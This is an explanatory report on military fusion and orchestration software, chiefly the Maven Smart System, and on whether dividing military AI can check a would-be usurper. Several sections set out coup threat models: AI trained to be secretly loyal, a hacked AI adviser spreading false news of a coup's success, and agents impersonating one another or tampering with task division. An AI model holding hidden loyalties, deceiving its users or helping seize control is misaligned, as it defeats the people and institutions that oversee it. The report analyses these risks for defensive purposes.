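# Data fusion and orchestration layers and the control of divided military AI systems

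## What are fusion and orchestration layers, and why divide military AI?

A fusion layer is software that combines data from many sources into one picture of people, objects and events. An orchestration layer is software that assigns tasks to separate systems, passes results between them and sets the order of the steps. Some military platforms do both jobs, and "the layer" here means a platform of that kind. Armed forces are building such software to connect equipment they bought separately. For example, the US concept of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. The Pentagon has made Palantir's Maven Smart System (MSS) central to that concept.

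Researchers who study seizures of power have meanwhile argued for dividing military AI among several suppliers and commanders, so that no single person can turn all of it against the government. An armed force could easily try to connect its systems for speed while also dividing them for safety. Whether it can do both depends on exactly what the software connects.

### Command, fusion, orchestration and tasking

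The US Department of Defense defines command and control as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. A fire officer does something similar at a burning building when she sends one crew to the roof and another to the hydrants. The US Air Force creates and trains a fighter squadron, but one of the eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, gives the squadron its orders.

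The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, distinguishes who commands the forces, which is a matter of legal authority and the chain of command, from how they command, which covers the sensors, computers and communications they use to make and communicate decisions. *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists these means more fully as personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. An armed force that installs a new layer rearranges these means, and it can do so without changing the law on who commands.

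*Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman, White and colleagues, 2023) defines data fusion as combining data to estimate the states of entities, where an entity may be a radio signal, a single aircraft or a whole situation. (The Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence group, drew up the JDL model in the late 1980s to clarify the vocabulary of a new field.) A car with driver assistance fuses data when it merges camera and radar readings into one estimate of where the vehicle ahead is. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how analysts in an operations centre without fusion read several displays, then type what they have read into yet another system. Practitioners call this "swivel chair" analysis, and CJADC2 is meant to replace it with data that arrive already integrated.

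A fused picture is only an estimate. Steinberg and colleagues insist on separating fusion from resource management, the control function that decides where to point the sensor or send the aircraft. The early model had blurred the two, and a revision in the late 1990s separated them. Bowman then proposed building systems from pairs of nodes, one that estimates and one that manages, so that each pair behaves like a partly independent agent. Engineers in this field therefore treat estimation and control as distinct functions but still have good reason to build them side by side.

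Orchestration belongs on the steering side. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon compared its concept to the ride-hailing service Uber. Riders use one application and drivers another; an algorithm matches them by distance, travel time and number of passengers, then gives the driver directions. In the military version, software would collect data from many sensors, identify targets with AI and recommend the best weapon for each. A fuller orchestration layer would also send the assignment to the unit that has the weapon. An Uber driver can turn down a trip, but the comparison does not establish whether a military unit or its software could turn down an assignment, which is a design choice.

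Tasking authority is the power to make a connected system or unit do something, as distinct from the power to see its data. An army headquarters, for example, may watch live video from an air force drone without being able to send the drone anywhere. Tasking authority is close to the legal notion of command. *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, an Air University paper, follows joint doctrine in defining command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates to assign missions. But someone can have one without the other. A technician with the right permissions may be able to task a drone that he has no authority to command, and an officer with lawful command may find that the software no longer accepts her orders. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service have asked who would hold decision authority in a fully connected force, since US commanders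 have traditionally delegated it separately for air, land, sea, space and cyberspace.

### The steps of a strike

When a target has just appeared, military planners break the attack into six steps. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial military reference, lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain, though it also applies to non-lethal work such as airdrops and information operations. The right-hand column of the table below shows one way to split the work among separate systems.

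| Step | What happens | A separate system that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up something that may be a target | A satellite with an image-recognition model |
| Fix | Operators establish what it is and exactly where | A signals-intelligence system that locates radio emissions |
| Track | Sensors follow it as it moves | A surveillance drone or ground radar |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon and check the legal limits; a commander approves | A program that matches weapons to targets |
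| Engage | A unit attacks or takes other action | A missile battery or an armed drone |
| Assess | Analysts judge the result and whether to strike again | A second drone with a damage-assessment model |

Partitioning means giving different security functions to separate AI systems, suppliers or commanders so that none holds all of them. For example, six companies could supply these systems and six commanders could control them. Each holder then has something like a veto, because whoever holds the targeting data can withhold the coordinates a missile battery needs to aim.

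The steps feed one another, however, so someone has to carry each result to the next system. In US operations centres, swivel-chair analysts were still largely doing this when GAO reported in April 2025. GAO's auditors treat the practice as a defect, and in war it is one, because it slows decisions and keeps analysts from using AI on the data. But it also puts a person at every point where data passes between systems, and an analyst who has to retype the coordinates of her own country's parliament is likely to ask why.

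GAO traces this separation in US forces to procurement. The Pentagon bought weapons for their individual performance and gave little priority to whether they could exchange data. The separation was not designed as a safeguard, so nobody had to decide to give up a protection against usurpers when the work of connecting the systems began.

### Why soldiers limit a usurper, and machines might not

Seizing power with a human army requires other people's help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build on this fact in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to take over a state. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or warn someone. Military coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues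 to be loyal too.

This limit is real but less strict than it sounds. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. According to Singh, a coup's success depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Few want to fight their own countrymen, and even fewer want to do so on the losing side. So the plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy some important buildings. If nobody contradicts the announcement, even units that dislike the plotters go along. A tenth of an army can therefore beat a majority that prefers the old government, if the soldiers in that majority don't know that most others share their preference.

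If robots fully replace soldiers, people plotting to seize power no longer need to persuade soldiers to help them. A robot has whatever loyalties its designers gave it, and three researchers at Forethought describe several ways this could go wrong. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that the machines put his orders first. The company behind the AI might train it to be secretly loyal to someone else. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might take control of machines that were secure when they were built. The researchers also describe plotters who need no existing army because AI lets them design and build one in secret.

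In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that as far as he knows, arms makers have not staged coups with their own products, and he gives two reasons. Their weapons need soldiers to operate them, and a country buys from many makers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle. The second would disappear if one AI developer pulled so far ahead that its models designed everyone's weapons. Davidson also applies Singh's logic to a robotic force. He thinks it would be enough for a coup if a tenth of the force were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing when the constitutional position was unclear.

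All of this concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when the study appeared in April 2025. The study considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, military strategy and hacking, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. It notes broad disagreement about whether and when such AI would arrive. Many researchers and industry leaders thought five or ten years plausible, and the study treats the prospect as probable enough to be worth examining. Forces made up mostly of people already use fusion and orchestration software, so their systems could be fully connected well before the AI that would make those connections most dangerous exists.

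### The Forethought proposals

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The appendix to *AI-Enabled Coups* develops this recommendation into more specific proposals that address two different dangers.

To guard against hidden loyalties, they propose what they call balance of production, in which several providers make autonomous military systems and none makes enough to enable a coup if it subverted its own products. They add that this is not enough, because if every provider relied on AI from the same developer, that developer could corrupt all the weapons through the models that design and pilot them. The providers' AI must therefore come from several independent projects.

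The researchers suggest two possible ways to prevent excessive power at the top. One is to have different autonomous weapons report to different people. The existing chain of command would remain, each junior officer would control a small group of weapons, and a general could move a large force only through those human subordinates. The other is to let a large group of weapons act as one, but require several people to approve an order before it takes effect. A bigger change of strategic objective could need more approvals, and a court might have the power to veto unlawful orders. The researchers also want each weapons system to have an off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it works whatever the neural network has learned.

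They say they do not know which rules would work best, and they accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They hope that many usurpers are opportunists who would never begin if the means were not readily available. That hope seems a fair basis for rules that cause little delay, but these rules may cause a good deal, since each human subordinate and each extra signature takes time. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials have argued that future wars may demand decisions within minutes or even seconds.

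Partitioning by function means that one system finds targets and another fires on them, and neither can do the other's job. A different approach is to ask several models to agree on the same decision. For example, Davidson suggested to AXRP that one company's AI might control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down.

Much of the Forethought scheme is, strictly speaking, neither of these. Its providers may each build complete weapons, and its junior officers each command a small force that can fight. This is closer to counterbalancing, which rulers used long before AI. They kept armed bodies independent of one another so that each could resist a coup by another. The difference affects how a division can fail. A part that holds one function can block a strike by withholding its work, though it cannot fight. When each part holds a share of the force, resisting a coup depends on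 the other parts recognizing what is happening and choosing to fight. If they don't, the usurper's own share may be enough for him to succeed.

The proposals measure division by the number of providers, AI projects, commanders and signatures, none of which covers the software that carries data and orders between the weapons. Drones from five makers, with AI from three developers and under forty different lieutenants, could still get their picture of events from one fusion layer and their tasks from one orchestration layer. Forethought's study also describes a similar scenario, in which most of a country's military personnel have come to rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at the same moment that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The other units keep their weapons and commanders but offer no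 serious opposition, because the plotters control what they believe. If a layer also carried tasking authority, whoever controlled it could give those units orders as well. The question is therefore what remains of the division once common software connects the parts.

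## How does the layer turn sensor data into an order?

The Maven Smart System (MSS) grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The project's early software looked for possible targets in drone video. MSS still does that and also supports the later steps of a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user can select a target that an AI model has found, compare the weapons nearby, order an attack and watch its effects, all in one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, and that people had to move detections between them by hand.

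Suppose a satellite photographs a truck beside a warehouse, and the truck might be a missile launcher. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps it illustrates come from public accounts of MSS and from manuals for the Palantir products that MSS probably uses. According to an unpublished company document that CSIS reviewed, MSS runs on Palantir's general platform. The Pentagon's configuration of its copy is not public.

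### From separate feeds to shared objects

MSS receives the satellite picture along with data from many other sources. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes that number from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and adds that, according to people in the industry, it has since grown significantly. Data relevant to a strike can include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents.

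Many sensors use their own data formats, so software first has to convert their output into a common one. A ground radar might give the truck's position as a bearing and distance from the radar, while a satellite company supplies an image with coordinates for its corners. The converted records need to use the same coordinate system, clock and names for things. Palantir's *Ontology design*, a guide for developers, recommends automated pipelines for such conversions and a different tool, the action type, for decisions by people or AI agents. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in a 2026 interview that before such software, people spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

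The converted records become objects in the ontology, the layer's shared list of object types, relations and permitted actions. Palantir's *The Ontology system* compares objects to nouns and actions to verbs. The truck would be a noun of the type "vehicle", with a position, a time, and links to the warehouse and to every report about it. A verb might be "nominate as target" or "assign strike". A verb's logic may be a simple rule, a machine-learning model or a language model, and using the verb can change records in other operational systems.

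The actions defined in the ontology turn a fusion layer into an orchestration layer. Palantir attaches access rules to actions as well as to data, so an officer can use an action only if her account has permission. Tasking authority inside the layer is therefore a software permission, and whoever writes the ontology decides which orders officers can give through it.

### Detection, fusion and human review

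People cannot look at all the images. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. Computer-vision models therefore scan the images first. When a model recognizes something, MSS puts a labeled yellow box around it, and a person confirms or rejects the label. This saves a lot of work, but analysts then mostly review what the models have flagged, and a launcher that every model missed would not be marked.

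Suppose a model does flag the truck. Before any report arrives, the software assumes that one truck in ten in this area is a launcher, which gives a prior probability of 0.10. The image model's report has a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning that the model gives such a report eight times as often for a real launcher as for an ordinary truck. Another agency then files its own report that the truck is a launcher, with a likelihood ratio of 5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by both ratios:

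Odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × 8 × 5 ≈ 4.44

Probability = 4.44 / (1 + 4.44) ≈ 0.82

The multiplication is correct only if the two reports are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. If the other agency had only passed on the image model's output, its report would add no information, and the software should leave out the factor of 5. The odds would then fall to 8/9 and the probability to about 0.47, so the truck would be slightly more likely to be harmless than not.

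An analyst who sees only the figure 0.82 cannot notice this. People have to record where each report came from and decide how the software treats reports with a common origin. Even 179 sources do not remove the problem, because several models may have learned from the same images and several agencies may have read the same message. Likewise, if detectors from three suppliers tend to make the same mistakes, they provide less of a check on one another than three independent detectors would.

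Palantir's software can record some of this history. *Create Target*, a page in Palantir's manual for programmers, shows a target record with fields for the algorithm, the model, the instructions the model received and its reasoning. In the page's example, the detection type is "AI_AUTO_DETECTION" and the reasoning is a single sentence about unusual heat signatures. A program can leave out all of these fields, along with the target's description and location, and create a target with little more than a name, a place on a list and security settings. An armed force could require a full record, and a reviewer would need one to work out whether two reports were really the same report.

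There is some evidence that users question the models. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. On another occasion, soldiers saw that changing weather had made an algorithm worse and got the developers to improve it. But these soldiers were working closely with the developers and could see the failures, whereas a report counted twice would be much harder to spot.

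### Ranking targets and weapons

After an analyst confirms the label, the truck becomes a card on a target board. Palantir's *Create a Target Board* lists five default columns: identified, prioritized, coordination, execution and complete. Staff move the card across the columns as the work proceeds. An armed force can replace these columns with its own, and the software requires only one column. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a sales brochure for the targeting module, includes required approvals among the adjustable settings, along with risk thresholds and connections to no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack.

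The brochure also describes how the software limits what each user sees. An imagery analyst, for example, might see only the columns for targets under investigation and targets awaiting approval. Probasco reports that MSS also adapts its screen to the user's role and clearance. These limits protect secrets and make it possible to work with allies. They also make an analyst who confirms that an object in an image is a truck less likely to learn why someone wanted to know than an analyst who works across several separate systems.

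The truck's place in the queue depends partly on rules that staff wrote earlier. Palantir's *Create High Priority Target List* shows how staff can specify kinds of target, the area where the list applies and the timing of an attack. When someone adds a new target, the software compares its subtype (the manual's example is "Red Car") with the list. The target's priority also depends on an attack guidance matrix, a table in which planners set out in advance which kinds of target to attack, when and how. The truck may go straight to the top of the queue if it enters the system as a launcher, or not appear at all if it enters as a delivery truck.

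The software then proposes a weapon. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks the available assets and lets the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In Stanley's demonstration, the software proposed using a heavy machine gun on a Stryker armoured vehicle against a car in a parking lot.

The Pentagon has not published the ranking formula, so the following one is also an invention. It adds up two penalties, and the asset with the lower score wins:

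Score = w1 × (minutes / 30) + w2 × risk

Here w1 and w2 are the weights for delay and for risk to civilians. Asset A can strike in 10 minutes with a risk of 0.6, and asset B in 25 minutes with a risk of 0.2. With weights of 0.7 for time and 0.3 for risk, A scores about 0.41 and B about 0.64, so the software recommends A, which has the lower score. If the weights are swapped, A scores 0.52 and B 0.39, and the software recommends B. The recommendation switches from B to A when the weight on time rises above about 0.44, even if nothing about the truck, the weapons or the people nearby has changed.

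The table shows how much someone can decide before the operator starts work. Each row changes one setting and keeps the others fixed, except that the last row starts from equal weights.

| Setting fixed in advance | Original value | Changed value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a launcher | 0.10 | 0.02 | The fused estimate falls from 0.82 to 0.45 |
| Treatment of the second report | Independent | Copy of the first | The fused estimate falls from 0.82 to 0.47 |
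| Probability needed to flag a target | 0.70 | 0.90 | The truck no longer appears as a target |
| Weights on time and risk | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | The recommendation changes from A to B |
| Number that divides the minutes | 30 | 60 | The recommendation changes from A to B |

In the last row, dividing the minutes by 60 halves the penalty for delay while both weights stay the same, so someone who checked only the weights would miss the change. An operator who can see both options may still choose B when the software recommends A. But she cannot choose a weapon that isn't connected to the layer, and she will not be asked about a truck that falls below the threshold.

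A planner has to choose a value for each setting and may have good reasons for the choice. The danger for a divided force is that changing one value can affect every unit that relies on the software. Six commanders could each review their recommendations carefully and still all work from the same altered threshold.

### The order and its aftermath

The operator now picks asset A and gives the order. The U.S. Marine Corps bought access to MSS for all its members in 2025. Its *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) describes a fully digital path from sensor to shooter. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), written for the defence publisher Janes, reports that a human can approve a target and let the platform connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a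 target and passed on the information with a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead told Rozouvan that the armed force decides how far to automate, within the law.

In an example a company representative gave Rozouvan, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a radio data network that NATO forces use, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The representative's company sells the platform, and the example concerns the platform in general, so it does not show that US forces use MSS this way.

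The pilot in this example can still refuse the order. But if everything she knows about the truck comes from the layer, she can check the order only against information from that same layer. An endpoint check, in which the unit tests an order independently of the layer, would need a separate source of information, such as the aircraft's own camera, and time to use it.

After the strike, staff use the same system to assess the result. In MSS they can watch surveillance feeds, and Palantir describes sending satellites to photograph the damage. The brochure also mentions a log of changes to each target, which could help an investigator work out who moved the card and when. Photographs of a burnt-out truck may confirm that the missile hit its aim point but give little evidence of whether the truck was a launcher. If staff record only the hit, a strike on a misidentified target goes into the system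 as a success.

### Language models and coordinating agents

Computer vision finds objects in pictures. Language models, added to MSS later, can answer questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across many detections. For example, an analyst could ask where a certain type of truck had parked during the past week and get an answer without opening hundreds of images. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses.

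CSIS describes several tools that Palantir has built on this ability. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, while Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organization's data and tools. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build functions that call a language model. These tools have used Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, but a dispute with the Pentagon has made its continued use uncertain. In a March 2026 example from Palantir, an outside company's system detected objects and sent the detections to MSS, where an agent could answer questions about them.

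An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It makes a plan, uses a tool such as a database search, reads the result and decides what to do next. When there are several agents, something has to divide the work among them. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating agent does this.

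Applied to the truck, the pattern would work roughly like this:

1. An officer asks what she could do about the truck before it leaves.
2. The coordinating agent splits her request into smaller tasks.
3. One specialized agent reviews the evidence that the truck is a launcher, another lists the available weapons, and another checks the weather and the roads. Each can use only the tools and data that its job requires.
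4. The coordinating agent combines their answers into a recommendation, with the evidence attached.
5. A person approves or rejects the recommendation before it can affect any weapon.

Braga and colleagues rule out offensive action by the agents themselves. Their design is a proposal without a prototype. MSS gives users tools for building agents, but public accounts do not establish that it runs strikes through a coordinator of this kind.

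The restricted tools resemble partitioning and limit the damage that a single faulty agent can cause, but the specialized agents still work on whatever tasks the coordinator gives them. An agent that receives only a position and a list of weapons would rank the weapons the same way whether the target was a launcher or a parliament. To refuse in the parliament's case, it would need permission to stop the work and information about what is at the position, who is asking and why, which is harder to get when knowledge is divided among the agents.

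The coordinator also gives an attacker an obvious target. According to research that Braga and colleagues cite, attacks in which one agent impersonates another or tampers with the division of tasks can succeed every time against systems without adequate safeguards. Their remedies include tracing each instruction to an authenticated person in the chain of command and checking whether the agents have drifted from the authorized goal. These remedies work against an intruder but offer little protection against a commander with legitimate access who gives an unlawful order, because the order would come from an authenticated source and the agents would be pursuing the goal he had authorized.

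Agents that do well on short tasks tend to do worse as the number of steps grows, because they lose track of earlier information and their errors build up. A strike has many steps that depend on one another, so doing well on each step in isolation would not guarantee a good overall result.

### What the performance figures measure

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) acknowledges that secrecy makes military planning software hard to evaluate from outside. Most of the publicly available figures on MSS concern its speed or how much work it handles.

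The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed MSS through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. John Cogbill, one of its generals, told a conference that the early exercises were about taking in data, using AI to find possible targets and passing them digitally to a unit that could fire (MeriTalk, 2024). The best-known comparison is between the corps's targeting cell and the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. Probasco writes that the corps's cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the earlier cell, which had more than 2,000.

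Probasco studied how the army and its contractors built MSS and did not test how well it worked. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The report gives no source for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or something else. The corps was firing at practice targets, whereas the earlier cell was fighting a war. The two staff numbers may not be comparable either, since one covers the people in a cell and the other seems to include everyone who supported it. At least 21 companies helped develop MSS, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises.

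CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, and The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* reports that Palantir cited it to investors. CSIS and Palantir were repeating the original study, so they added no new evidence. The study makes it credible that far fewer people can now handle the same flow of targets, because the software has taken over so much searching and retyping, but it does not establish that each person has become a hundred times as productive.

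There is even less evidence for other speed claims. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US advocacy group, says that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute, but it doesn't explain how these times were measured. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

In the 2026 war with Iran, MSS helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's number. Planners usually prepare the first strikes of a war well in advance, and the total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within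 range, so these figures don't show how many of the strikes US forces could have carried out without MSS.

Speed also leaves less time for review. Army leaders told Probasco that they hoped firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be plenty for reviewing a tank in an open field, but it is very little for finding out whether two reports about a truck have the same origin. If two people have to approve each target, each gets only 36 seconds.

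The little public evidence on accuracy is not very reassuring. According to press accounts of tests, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the desert landscapes that dominated its training data. The models have probably improved since then, and a person is supposed to catch their errors, but that person can work only with the information on the screen. Breaking Defense reported that a strike on the first day of the Iran war killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. The report does not establish what part MSS played. A fast system can still deliver outdated information. Palantir advertises warnings about the age of intelligence, but these help only if someone has recorded the date correctly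 and has time to act on the warning.

At the conference where he gave the Iran figures, Stanley said that his office tests its algorithms diligently, and that people and machines checking each other make fewer mistakes than either would alone. That is plausible, and data from the war could help test it. Braga and colleagues propose measuring how often people using their own design override a recommendation and how long they take to approve one. With similar figures for MSS, and an independent count of strikes on wrongly identified targets, outsiders could begin to judge whether its human reviewers are making decisions or mostly approving the system's recommendations. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published such figures.

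## How far have armed forces joined their functions?

By 2026 every US combatant command used the Maven Smart System (MSS), mostly to combine intelligence and to find and strike targets. Officials had also connected some supply and personnel data and were working to add readiness and budget data. No public evidence linked MSS to the command of nuclear weapons. Most of this growth came after 2023. Before then, the Pentagon had a plan to connect its forces but kept adding separate systems.

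### From one concept to many projects

The Pentagon outlined its plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) in 2019, and in January 2020 the deputy secretary of defense chartered a team to coordinate it. Officials described the goal as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", so that a Navy radar could guide an Army missile, for example. A senior Air Force official later told GAO that few people still found this idea realistic or helpful. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined", the military term for working with allies, to the name. Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), wanted to signal that US forces fight alongside allies all the time (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*).

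Each military department meanwhile ran its own project. The Air Force worked on the Advanced Battle Management System to let commanders direct air and space forces from scattered locations. The Navy's Project Overmatch focused on communications for widely dispersed ships, and the Army used Project Convergence to test faster ways of using data in battle. The combatant commands had projects too. GAO gives examples from eight of the eleven, including a logistics dashboard at Transportation Command and the Joint Fires Network, a prototype at Indo-Pacific Command for planning and carrying out strikes by several services.

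The CDAO took a more experimental approach, bringing commands together about every three months to work on a specific problem with live data. It had held twelve of these events when GAO reported in April 2025. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2, a software term for a first version good enough to use. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) traces that version to these experiments. According to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Maven provided the cloud infrastructure, software and AI for the CDAO's work. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year MSS contract worth up to $480 million, initially covering five combatant commands. A year later it raised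 the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

In October 2024 the coordinating team listed twelve functions that systems under CJADC2 should perform. Some are fusion, such as tracking targets over time and comparing the people a commander has with those she needs. Others are orchestration, such as passing orders to subordinate commanders, managing rules of engagement and giving direction to allied forces. The Pentagon's requirements also call for decentralized execution, in which subordinates receive a mission and decide how to accomplish it, so headquarters need not direct every unit even if the units share a common system.

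GAO's auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding which projects to fund or for measuring progress. Several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Air Force officials said the team's strategy documents had not changed how they thought about command systems. The Pentagon had nonetheless requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025.

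Units that ran successful experiments often did not pass on what they learned, so others risked paying to solve the same problems again. Contractors' proprietary interfaces made software hard to connect, and overly strict classification kept commands from sharing data. The officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the classification problem, and the leaders of the coordinating team considered it outside their responsibilities. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations in full and the third in part.

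These obstacles would also have hampered a usurper, who would probably not have found Indo-Pacific Command's strike plans in Transportation Command's dashboard. The lack of tracking also makes it hard to say how far armed forces have joined their functions. Outsiders have to use speeches, budget papers and press reports to work out which systems are connected.

### The 2026 push for a common platform

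Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg tried to settle some of this in a memo on March 9, 2026. He wanted to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy, and he ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that this is the most permanent status a Pentagon program can have.

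Feinberg also moved responsibility for running MSS from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, to the CDAO. He gave officials 30 days to transfer oversight, and he put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports almost two dozen tasks with September deadlines. Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, told DefenseScoop that it expected no disruption and wanted to use MSS more widely. Transportation Command described MSS as one of several tools it uses, which suggests that some of the older systems remained.

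It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Some press accounts describe MSS as a program of record from the day of the memo. But on September 22, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described a transition due by the end of the fiscal year, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced its completion. Palantir had already written in 2024 that Project Maven became a program of record when it moved to the NGA in 2023. Emelia Probasco, who studied MSS at Georgetown University before the memo, told DefenseScoop that the new status mainly signalled to the services that they should organize training and maintenance. She thought MSS had grown so quickly because it had so little structure.

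In the same memo, Feinberg asked Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, to consider appointing one manager for CJADC2 across the whole department and to assess whether MSS should have its permanent home in a CJADC2 program office. Pentagon leaders have since floated a related Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine MSS with another CDAO product, the Edge Data Mesh, in a new platform. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* reports that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury is leading related work, but a Pentagon official would say only that the department was still evaluating its options. Anonymous sources cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed very little evidence of progress beyond "fragmented deployments". In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

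The number of MSS users grew faster than the organization around them. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September that more than 100,000 people used the system, up from about 50,000 in January, before the war with Iran. He did not say how many of them could approve a target or order an attack. Many may only read a map or enter data, so the increase is better evidence of shared information than of shared tasking authority.

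The Marine Corps announced an agreement for all its members in 2025. However, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the licence in force until this autumn covered only certain commands, and only on the military's Secret-level network. Since October 1, 2026, all Marine commands, including the reserves, can get accounts on any network they are authorized to use. About 5,500 Marines used the Maven Smart System (MSS) in the month before an August training summit. Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard added MSS to its modernization plan in November, but this does not show that crews are using it.

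### What the budget figures cover

Press reports give several funding totals for Maven, and some of them overlap. The largest differences come from mixing up annual budget requests, contract limits and the budgets of related projects.

| Amount | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1.5 billion | Wider access to MSS | Fiscal 2027 request |
| Over $2 billion | Mission Command Applications, including the MSS money above | Fiscal 2027 request |
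| $2.3 billion | MSS and the Joint Fires Network | Fiscal 2027 request |
| Nearly $1.3 billion | The most the Pentagon can spend under the 2024 MSS contract | Through 2029 |
| $10 billion | An Army framework agreement that consolidated 75 Palantir contracts | Signed July 2025 |

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* explains the first two amounts. Mission Command Applications pays for software licences, engineers who connect new data sources, outside companies that build applications for MSS, and cloud computing. It also includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre for units with poor connections. The Pentagon planned to spend about $240 million on this program in fiscal 2026, so the request is roughly eight times as large. Officials wrote that they wanted to move from scattered deployments to a "single pane of glass".

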